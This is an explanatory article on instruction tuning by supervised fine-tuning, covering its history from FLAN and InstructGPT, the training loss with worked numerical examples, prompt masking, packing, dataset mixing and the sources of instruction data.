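# Instruction tuning by supervised fine-tuning: how it generalises to new tasks and how it differs from reinforcement learning from feedback

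## What is instruction tuning, and what problem did it solve?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests written in ordinary language. It starts with a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on pairs of instructions and the responses the model should give. A pair might be a request to translate a sentence and its translation, or a question and its answer. In 2021, researchers at Google and elsewhere reported that this training also improved models on kinds of task that were not in the pairs. The method has since become a routine step in building chat assistants.

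Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to raise the probability of given target responses to given prompts. These target responses are called demonstrations, whether a person or another model wrote them. Instruction tuning is SFT in which the prompts state tasks in natural language, usually many different ones. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

### Next-token prediction and base models

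Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

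The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining. A training program has the model predict each token in a vast collection of web pages and books from the tokens before it, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that came next more probable. Good predictions require knowledge as well as grammar. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires literary history. A model with only this training is called a base model.

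A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Many tasks can be written in this form. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a line that begins with "Q:", asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and ends with "A:". A good model should then give a high probability to "Charles" as the next word, and to "Darwin" after that. It predicts an answer largely because one follows "A:" in documents with this layout.

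A plain request may not cue a base language model to answer. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences." It produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) reproduces this output in its chapter on post-training. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, began its response to the same prompt with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

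Both outputs continue the same text, and GPT-3's is a reasonable prediction of what would come next on a web page. A request for an explanation fit for a six-year-old could easily belong to a list of similar requests, on a worksheet or a page of writing exercises. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same diagnosis to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. He said that GPT-3, asked about the moon landing, might go on to request explanations of climate change and the big bang. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, trace the failure to the training objective. Pretraining optimises a model only to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.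 They add that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at following a user's intent.

A model can therefore fail to give an answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training of InstructGPT as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users could draw out only with carefully built prompts. OpenAI argued that the extra training could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

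### The gap between zero-shot and few-shot prompting

Around 2020, the usual way to get good performance on a language task was to fine-tune a pretrained model on that task alone. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, developers had to collect thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. The paper explored an alternative that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and specifies the task entirely in the prompt. A few-shot prompt contains as many solved examples as fit in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt contains a single example, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction.

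GPT-3's scores depended heavily on the setting. The table gives Brown and colleagues' results for the full model of 175 billion parameters. The three question sets test factual knowledge without giving the model any reference text, and BLEU measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (% correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
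| Natural Questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |

The translation row is the most telling, because one solved example raised the score by more than 12 points. One sentence pair is too little to learn French from, but it can show the model that a translation should come next and what form it should take. The question-answering results also fit this interpretation. Examples added only about 7 points on TriviaQA, compared with 27 on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on.

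Another of their tests, LAMBADA, isolates the problem of form. The task is to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be exactly one word and end the sentence, so a base model also gives probability to other valid continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank and put several solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With a single example it was only 72.5%, perhaps, they suggest, because the model needed several to pick up the pattern.

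Scaling did not seem likely to close the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores, which often widened as models grew. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) started from this problem and proposed that models may do poorly on prompts without examples because those prompts look too different from the pretraining text. If so, training on many written instructions should help, and people could then use the models without first collecting solved examples for every request.

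### Origins

Researchers trained single models on many tasks before they began describing those tasks in instructions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's post-training textbook *The RLHF Book*, counts Google's T5 among the early steps. T5 treated every task as text in and text out, so translation, summarisation and classification could share one model and one training run, with a short label in the input to identify the task. In 2020 Khashabi and colleagues did something similar within question answering. They trained one model, UnifiedQA, on datasets with different question formats, including multiple choice, yes-or-no questions and questions about a passage.

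Natural Instructions, a collection from 2021, replaced the labels with real explanations. Researchers had built many language datasets by paying crowdworkers to write or annotate examples, and the crowdworkers needed guidelines. Natural Instructions reused those guidelines as input for models. Jurafsky and Martin reprint one that required workers to answer a question from a passage, limit any phrase copied from the passage to five words, and write dates as day, month and year. A model with this text in its prompt had roughly the same guidance as a newly hired annotator.

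Two projects of the same year, FLAN and T0, gave the method its familiar form. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 existing datasets. They wrote ten templates per dataset to turn each record into an instruction and a target. A template is a fixed wording with slots, such as a question about the sentiment of a film review with a gap for the review. To find out whether the model had learned anything general, they tested it on held-out tasks, removing every dataset of the same type from training. Before testing on natural language inference, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, they removed all the natural language inference datasets. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both were tested zero-shot, meaning without any examples in the prompt. T0, by Sanh and colleagues, also used templates and held-out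 tasks, with a much smaller model.

### Two aims under one name

The term "instruction tuning" soon covered projects with different goals. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) sorts them by whether the model is meant to generalise to unseen tasks or to unseen instructions.

FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct belong with the work on unseen tasks. Tk-Instruct was trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, the much larger successor of Natural Instructions. In these projects a task is well defined, usually as a dataset with reference answers, and the researchers can say exactly which tasks were in training. Kung and Peng count 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks for Tk-Instruct. A program can score the outputs by comparing them with the reference answers.

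InstructGPT, by contrast, was meant to answer whatever OpenAI's customers typed. Alpaca and Vicuna, two openly released models from 2023, were also meant to handle users' requests of any kind. Both were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Users' requests have no clear task boundaries. When contractors sorted a set of prompts from OpenAI's customers, they classed 45.6% as open-ended generation, such as writing a story, and 11.2% as brainstorming. Only 3.5% were classification and 2.6% were answering questions from a supplied text, although such exercises make up much of the academic collections. Often there is no single right answer to compare a response with, so people have to judge which response is better.

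A good score on held-out academic tasks is weak evidence that users will like a model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data and on the T0 data and had people compare the results on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Judges preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73.4% of the time, against 29.8% for the FLAN version and 26.8% for the T0 version. This gap overstates the effect of the data, because InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison is with GPT-3 after supervised training on OpenAI's own demonstrations, and the FLAN and T0 versions did only slightly worse than that model. Generalisation also matters for models built around users. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

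### The place of SFT in post-training

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the base model on these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher on the reward model. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model trained in this last step a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

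Post-training is all training that comes after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: SFT, training on preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, applies them in that order. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for RLVR. The standard recipe of the InstructGPT period used about 10,000 instruction examples.

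Reinforcement learning has since taken over much of post-training. Lambert's 2026 talk cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Lambert attributes most of the increase to reinforcement learning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that SFT is in principle unnecessary by training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly on a base model. However, DeepSeek began training the full R1 model with SFT on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples from R1-Zero.

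SFT remains the usual first stage in 2026. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) find it at the start of the recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Xiaomi also started with SFT for MiMo-V2-Flash, then trained about six specialist models and merged their skills into one model by on-policy distillation. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from any other source, such as the demonstrations in ordinary instruction tuning. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist by reducing the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft instead began with reinforcement learning on three specialists, then used SFT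 on their outputs to combine them in a single model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

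## How does a model learn from input-output pairs?

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model in thousands of small steps, as pretraining does, but each step uses a batch of prompts with their demonstrations.

A single pair can show how one training step works. Wei and colleagues illustrate FLAN's translation data with the prompt "Please translate this sentence to French: The dog runs." and the target "Le chien court". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each French word is one token.

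### Chat templates and the end of a response

Most post-training datasets store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes three early roles. The system message holds background instructions such as a persona, user messages hold the person's requests, and assistant messages hold the model's responses. A chat template is a short piece of code that converts this list into one sequence of tokens, using special tokens to mark each message's role, beginning and end. The translation pair becomes an opening marker for the user's turn, the request, a closing marker, an opening marker for the assistant's turn, the French sentence and a closing marker.

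When someone uses the model, the software builds the same sequence but stops after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, and the software halts it once it generates the closing marker. The demonstration includes that marker, so training raises its probability like that of any other target token, and the model learns to end its answers.

An exercise in the *RLHF Book* fine-tunes a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, and prints its responses to a fixed set of prompts every 50 steps. At step 0, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and then stops generating.

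### The loss

Call the prompt x and the tokens of the response y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss for one pair is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to token number t of the response, given the prompt and all the earlier response tokens. The logarithm is the natural one. A token to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

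Suppose the model gives the three French words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the closing marker.)

| Target token | Probability | Loss | Gradient on the token's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.2 | 1.61 | −0.8 |
| chien | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| court | 0.8 | 0.22 | −0.2 |

The losses add up to 2.53, with a mean of 0.84. The three probabilities multiply to 0.08, the probability that the model produces the whole sentence, and −log 0.08 is also 2.53. Minimising the sum therefore maximises the probability of the complete demonstration.

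Training code often averages the loss over tokens instead of summing it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that divides by the total number of response tokens in the dataset. Under this average, a 1,000-token essay has as much weight as more than 300 three-word translations combined.

The 0.5 for "chien" is its probability after "Le", even though the model would have begun with "Le" only one time in five. Training always supplies the demonstration's earlier tokens, whatever the model would have generated. This practice, called teacher forcing, makes training fast because every earlier token is available in advance, so the program can compute the probabilities for the whole response in one pass through the network instead of generating it token by token.

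### From the loss to the update

The last layer of the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If zₖ is the logit of token k, pₖ is its predicted probability, and y is the target (the demonstrated token), the loss at one position is −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − 1 for the target token and pₖ for every other token.

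At the first position of the translation, suppose the remaining probability is split between "The" (0.5), "Un" (0.2) and one other token (0.1). The gradient is then −0.8 for "Le" and +0.5, +0.2 and +0.1 for the others. Training moves against the gradient, so the score of "Le" rises and the other three fall, each in proportion to its probability. If one step changed the scores by these amounts, the probability of "Le" would rise from 0.2 to 0.44. In a real network, training can change the scores only through the parameters. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter contributed to the scores, and an optimiser then changes every parameter by a small amount that depends on the learning rate.

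The push on a target token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so less expected tokens move the scores more. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ProFit* that the size of the gradient with respect to the parameters is also at least a constant times 1 − p, if the parameters can shift the scores in any direction.

This emphasis on surprising tokens helps when they contain information the model has not learned, but it can do harm when they only reflect one writer's choice of words. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing −log p with −p, an objective that other researchers derived by rewriting SFT as a policy gradient. The change multiplies the gradient by p, so the pushes on the three target tokens in the translation example become 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16, and "Le" no longer gets the largest push.

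The better objective depended on what the base model already knew. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the training tokens a mean probability of about 0.8 before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it averaged 36.5% on five tests with the −p objective and 22.7% with the standard loss. For puzzles built from letters drawn in text characters, the mean probability was about 0.01, and the standard loss worked better. For medical questions, the mean probability was about 0.5, and the two objectives performed almost equally.

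The gradient also lowers the score of every alternative to the target, including good ones. After "Le chien", the word "est" could begin another correct translation ("est en train de courir"), but its score falls just as the scores of wrong words do. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into essential and replaceable ones, and found that most low-probability tokens were replaceable. When they left low-probability tokens out of the loss, the average score rose from 41.4 to 52.3 for Qwen3-4B, but only from 26.7 to 27.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

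### Prompt masking

Pretraining computes the loss on every token of a text, whereas instruction tuning normally computes it only on the response. Setting the loss on the prompt tokens to zero is called prompt masking. The model still uses the prompt to predict the response, but it isn't trained to write prompts. According to the *RLHF Book*, developers working with conversations of several turns commonly train on either every assistant message or only the last one.

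Masking is a convention, and experiments do not show it to be the best setting. In the translation example, it leaves only three tokens to learn from. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*, studied data with similarly short responses. Giving prompt tokens a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.5, improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. A weight near 1 was better for tests with long answers.

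Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights of the prompt and the response across five base models and three datasets, training 525 models. The standard setting did not give the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. This figure overstates what a developer could expect, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings using the same tests that measured the gain. The gain was below 3% in more than half of the combinations.

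### Packing

Demonstrations vary in length, but graphics processors handle a batch as a rectangular block of tokens. Short examples can be padded with empty tokens, but this wastes computation. Packing instead joins several examples into one long sequence. FLAN used packing in 2021, and *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports using it to fill sequences of 32,768 tokens. Because a language model normally draws on everything earlier in its sequence, packed examples could influence those that follow. An additional mask can prevent this by letting each token draw only on its own example. *Olmo 3* describes such a mask for an earlier training stage on long documents.

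Packing also allows a higher learning rate. A packed batch contains more useful tokens, so its gradient is a less noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset, and training can take larger steps without becoming unstable. The *RLHF Book* gives this as part of the reason Olmo 3's learning rate for SFT was five to eight times that of its predecessor, OLMo 2.

### Mixing datasets of unequal size

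A collection of many tasks usually contains some datasets that are far larger than others. If the program draws examples at random from the whole pool, the largest datasets dominate. If it draws equally from every dataset, it repeats the small ones many times. Wei and colleagues chose a compromise for FLAN that came from the work on T5. They kept at most 30,000 training examples per dataset, then sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, counting no dataset as larger than 3,000. For a dataset with nᵢ examples,

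shareᵢ = min(nᵢ, 3,000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3,000)

If each dataset's weight is its number of examples, up to a limit of 3,000, then three datasets of 30,000, 10,000 and 1,000 examples have weights of 3,000, 3,000 and 1,000. Their shares are about 43%, 43% and 14%. Without the limit, the shares would be about 73%, 24% and 2%.

| Dataset size | Weight | Share | Examples drawn per 7,000 | Average uses of each example |
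|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3/7 | 3,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 3/7 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/7 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

An example in the smallest dataset thus comes up ten times as often as one in the largest. For each example, the FLAN program also randomly picked one of the templates for that example's dataset.

The Olmo 3 developers chose their data mixture by experiment. They began with a base mixture of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and trained a separate model on each combination. Most categories helped on some tests and hurt on others. Data with precise formatting instructions, for example, raised the score on a test of instruction following from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6.

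### Training settings in 2021 and today

The table compares the settings for FLAN with those for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data.

| Setting | FLAN (2021) | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 7 billion |
| Training data | 62 datasets, at most 30,000 examples each | 2,152,112 examples |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
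| Length of training | 30,000 steps | 2 epochs |
| Tokens per batch | 8,192 | About 1 million |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens of input, 256 of target | 32,768 tokens per packed sequence |
| Total tokens | About 250 million | 3.4 billion |

FLAN's token total is calculated from its number of training steps and its batch size. Training FLAN took about 60 hours on 128 Google TPU v3 cores. Olmo 3 processed over ten times as many tokens in about a ninth as many steps because its batches were much larger. Nearly 90,000 of Olmo 3's examples came from the FLAN collection.

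The Olmo developers limited training to two epochs to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does worse on new ones. They tried several learning rates and chose the final version using a set of benchmarks and some informal questioning. They started the Instruct model from one they had already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, rather than from the base model. When they tested this choice on an intermediate version, it raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8. The reasoning model's SFT used 45.4 billion tokens, about 13 times as many as the Instruct run, for a similar number of examples.

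Some recipes from 2026 are larger still. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an ordinary instruction run of three epochs and about 47 billion tokens. The learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the pretraining peak, then fell gradually to a tenth of that value. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports fine-tuning its largest model on 330 billion tokens, more than a thousand times FLAN's total. The team also placed SFT after reinforcement learning, to close gaps found in testing. At this scale SFT resembles a further stage of pretraining, and the team kept most of the settings from the stage before post-training.

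### Information missing from the loss

The loss does not compare responses. If a dataset holds an excellent answer and a mediocre answer to the same question, training raises the probability of both. The loss also does not reflect how bad a mistake is. If "chat" (cat) and "toutou" (doggy) each have probability 0.1 where the target is "chien", training pushes both scores down equally, although "chat" is a mistranslation and "toutou" is only too informal.

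An experiment with Olmo 3 shows that comparisons can carry information that demonstrations lack. After SFT, the reasoning model got worse when its developers fine-tuned it further on responses from a strong model, Qwen3 32B. They then paired such responses with worse ones from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, improved the model on most of their tests.

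Teacher forcing also keeps the model's own mistakes out of training. In the translation example, the model would begin with something other than "Le" 80% of the time. The loss measures its predictions after "Le" and "Le chien", but not after "The" or "Un". Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the basic limits of imitation. Demonstrations can include errors followed by corrections, as many reasoning traces do, but in off-policy data these are the errors of whoever wrote the demonstration, and the model being trained may make different ones.

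## Where do the instruction pairs come from?

Supervised fine-tuning treats every demonstration as correct, so a model learns the mistakes and habits in its data along with the skills. Researchers built the first large collections by rewriting academic datasets with templates. Paid writers and volunteers wrote later ones, and from 2022 researchers also used language models to generate pairs. Most current mixtures combine all of these sources.

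### Academic datasets rewritten with templates

By 2021, researchers had published hundreds of labelled datasets for tasks such as question answering and summarisation, and templates could turn them into instruction pairs with little work. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), the collection that supplied T0's training data. Its 36 contributors, from 24 institutions, wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents the web tool that the contributors used, which shows a new template's output on real records.

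Each dataset has several templates, so one record can yield many pairs. The table shows four P3 templates applied to a record from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Template | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Answer the following question. Who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon was published? | Harry S. Truman |
| Informal | I've always wondered: Who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon was published? | Harry S. Truman |
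| Exam layout | Question: Who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon was published? Answer: | Harry S. Truman |
| Inverted | Guess a question that has the answer "Harry S. Truman" | Who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon was published? |

The inverted template swaps the record's question and answer, which creates a new task from old data. FLAN did the same in up to three of its ten templates for each dataset, for instance by asking for a film review that expresses a given sentiment.

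Small choices in a template affect what the model learns to produce. P3's guidelines required the target to contain only the answer, without an opening such as "The answer is". Wei and colleagues listed the permitted answers in FLAN's classification prompts, because a model might otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

Task definitions in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN. Most tasks also come with correct and incorrect sample outputs and an explanation of each. The 88 contributors, some of them students working on a class project, adapted existing datasets, reused intermediate steps from crowdsourcing work, and invented exercises such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each contribution usually went through four to six rounds of review.

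*OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows how differently the collections present the same record. In the record, which comes from COPA, a test of cause and effect, a terrorist sets off a bomb, and the model must choose between the bomb exploding and someone deactivating it. Super-NaturalInstructions includes a long explanation of the task and the input format, and the target answer is "1". FLAN uses the question "What is the effect?", and the target answer is the full sentence "The bomb exploded." CrossFit gives the premise and two lettered options with no instruction.

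The next table gives the sizes of the main collections. Most of the figures come from a timeline in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023). The task counts are only roughly comparable because each team defined a task differently.

| Collection | Datasets or tasks | Examples | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | 62 | 4.4 million | Ten templates per dataset |
| P3 (2021) | 62 | 12 million | Templates from many contributors |
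| Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) | 1,616 | 5 million | Long definitions and incorrect examples |
| xP3 (2022) | 71 | 81 million | 46 languages |
| OPT-IML (2022) | 1,991 | 18 million | Eight earlier collections in one |
| Flan 2022 | 1,836 | 15 million | Few-shot prompts and worked reasoning |

Much of this growth came from merging existing collections. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML also appear in Flan 2022. The two teams disagreed about whether to include inverted tasks, which swap a task's input and output, for example by giving the model a program and asking for the problem it solves. Iyer and colleagues, who built OPT-IML, removed templates that changed a dataset's original task. Flan 2022 added three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones in datasets that had none, and Longpre and colleagues found that leaving these out lowered scores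 on held-out tasks.

xP3 extended P3 with 30 multilingual datasets, but Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, kept its instructions in English. A Chinese reading exercise thus came with an English request. Some languages, including Twi, appeared only in translation tasks. In a second version, the team translated many of the instructions by machine. This improved the larger model's results on instructions in other languages, though its score on an inference test with English instructions fell from about 53% to 49%.

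Templates also pass on errors in the source data. A sample translation pair in the FLAN paper matches an English sentence about the town of Nordenham with a German target about a 30-metre drop in the land near Loyermoor. P3's templates for WebQuestions pick one of the listed answers at random. For a question asking the name of Justin Bieber's brother, the list includes both Jaxon Bieber and his sister, Jazmyn.

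A more basic weakness is the mismatch with OpenAI's customer prompts, most of which asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

### Pairs written by people

According to Ouyang and colleagues, customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had contractors write the first prompts for InstructGPT. Some were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with several solved examples, and others were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on a subset of the resulting demonstrations, then collected the prompts that customers typed into its test interface. It took at most 200 prompts per customer and filtered out personal information.

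A typical prompt was "Write a story about a wise frog", and the demonstration was a story. OpenAI screened and trained about 40 contractors for the project. They had to infer from the prompt alone what a stranger wanted, and skipped requests that were too unclear. More than 96% of the data were in English. OpenAI never published the data, so other groups had to make their own.

In April 2023, the data software company Databricks released Dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 pairs written by more than 5,000 of its employees, who were told not to use generative AI. In one pair, the instruction is a question about when Virgin Australia started operating, accompanied by a passage about the airline, and the response gives the date from the passage. Dolly covers a fairly narrow range of office-style requests, such as summarising, classifying and brainstorming.

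OpenAssistant collected whole conversations. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher and Schuhmann (2023) report that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave them 461,292 quality ratings. The messages form over 10,000 conversation trees, in which one message can have several alternative replies. Developers can fine-tune on the best-rated path through a tree or use the ratings to train a reward model.

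The Aya project recruited volunteers for languages that most collections neglected. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) gathered about 204,000 pairs from fluent speakers of 65 languages for *Aya Dataset*. The project also published a collection that adds templated and translated data. *Aya Model* (2024) gives its size as 513 million examples, so the volunteers' pairs make up about 0.04% of it. For the templated part, contributors wrote instructions in 74 languages instead of translating them from English.

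At the other extreme, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only 1,000 examples in *LIMA* to test whether a strong base model needs more. They took 750 from internet forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. For each wikiHow pair, the article's title (such as "How to cook an omelette?") became the prompt and its text became the response.

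From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, Zhou and colleagues accepted only top answers with a score of at least 10. They then dropped answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, and any in the first person, since these didn't sound like an assistant. To test the filters, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's answers half a point higher on a six-point scale. Because the filters removed both poor answers and answers in the wrong style, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

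Zhou and colleagues describe writing instruction pairs as laborious, and the work gets harder as the subjects become more specialised. Few volunteers who can write an omelette recipe can also write a correct proof or a long computer program.

### Pairs generated by models

*Self-Instruct* (2022), by Yizhong Wang and colleagues, replaced most of the human writing with GPT-3. It needs people only for 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one solved example. One seed asks for an egg-free breakfast with protein and 700 to 1,000 calories, and its answer suggests an oatmeal and banana protein shake with bacon. The method then runs in a loop:

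1. A program samples eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model once it has produced some, and puts them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task or not.
3. For ordinary tasks, GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the output. For classification, it writes the possible labels first and then an input to fit each label, because otherwise most of its inputs tend to fit the same label.
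4. A filter discards any instruction whose wording overlaps too much with one already in the pool. It also drops tasks that a text model cannot do, such as describing an image, and examples that give different outputs for the same input.
5. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

The result was about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 examples. The filter checks novelty and form, but not whether an answer is right. When an expert reviewed 200 of the instructions with one example each, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable output. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on Super-NaturalInstructions by 33 percentage points, to nearly the level of an early InstructGPT. A base model can evidently learn to attempt the task it is given even when some of the example answers are flawed.

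*Unnatural Instructions*, from the same month, used a simpler prompt. Honovich and colleagues showed an OpenAI model three examples and had it write a fourth. They collected 64,000 examples this way, then had the model reword the instructions, which brought the total to about 240,000.

Stanford researchers adapted Self-Instruct for Alpaca in March 2023. They had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 pairs for less than $500, then trained Meta's LLaMA, a weaker model, on them. In the first pair, the instruction is to give three tips for staying healthy, and the response lists a balanced diet, regular exercise and enough sleep. Other researchers later kept Alpaca's instructions and had GPT-4 write new responses. Li (2023), in *Large Multimodal Models*, says this approach became popular because it is cheaper and faster than human annotation.

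Vicuna's developers used real people's requests, paired with ChatGPT's responses. They trained LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. Li puts the data at about 150,000 conversations, though the first release used only about 70,000. The conversations often run over several turns, but they are not a random sample, because users choose which ones to share.

Instruction data can also be generated without a stronger teacher model. In *ALMA* (2024), the developers started with 5,000 seed prompts and repeatedly showed a base model three to five of them, until it had generated 100 million distinct new prompts. Common requests dominated the pool, so the developers grouped the prompts into a million clusters by similarity and, for each training round, took one unused prompt from each of many clusters.

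The main weakness of all these corpora is that they depend on the teacher model that writes the responses. The student model trained on them learns the teacher's errors, and may copy its style more easily than its knowledge.

### Pairs that barely need their instruction

A less obvious fault of templated, human-written and generated corpora is that a model can learn to produce the target response while largely ignoring which task the instruction sets. The same sentence might answer a question about a passage, summarise it or serve as its title.

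Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measure this. For an instruction I, an input X and an output Y, they have a language model write K other instructions that a user might plausibly give for the same input. A base model then scores the output under each of them:

score = log [ p(Y | I, X) / ((1/K) Σₖ p(Y | Iₖ, X)) ]

If the output has probability 0.3 under its own instruction and 0.03 on average under the alternatives, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. If the instruction makes no difference, the score is zero.

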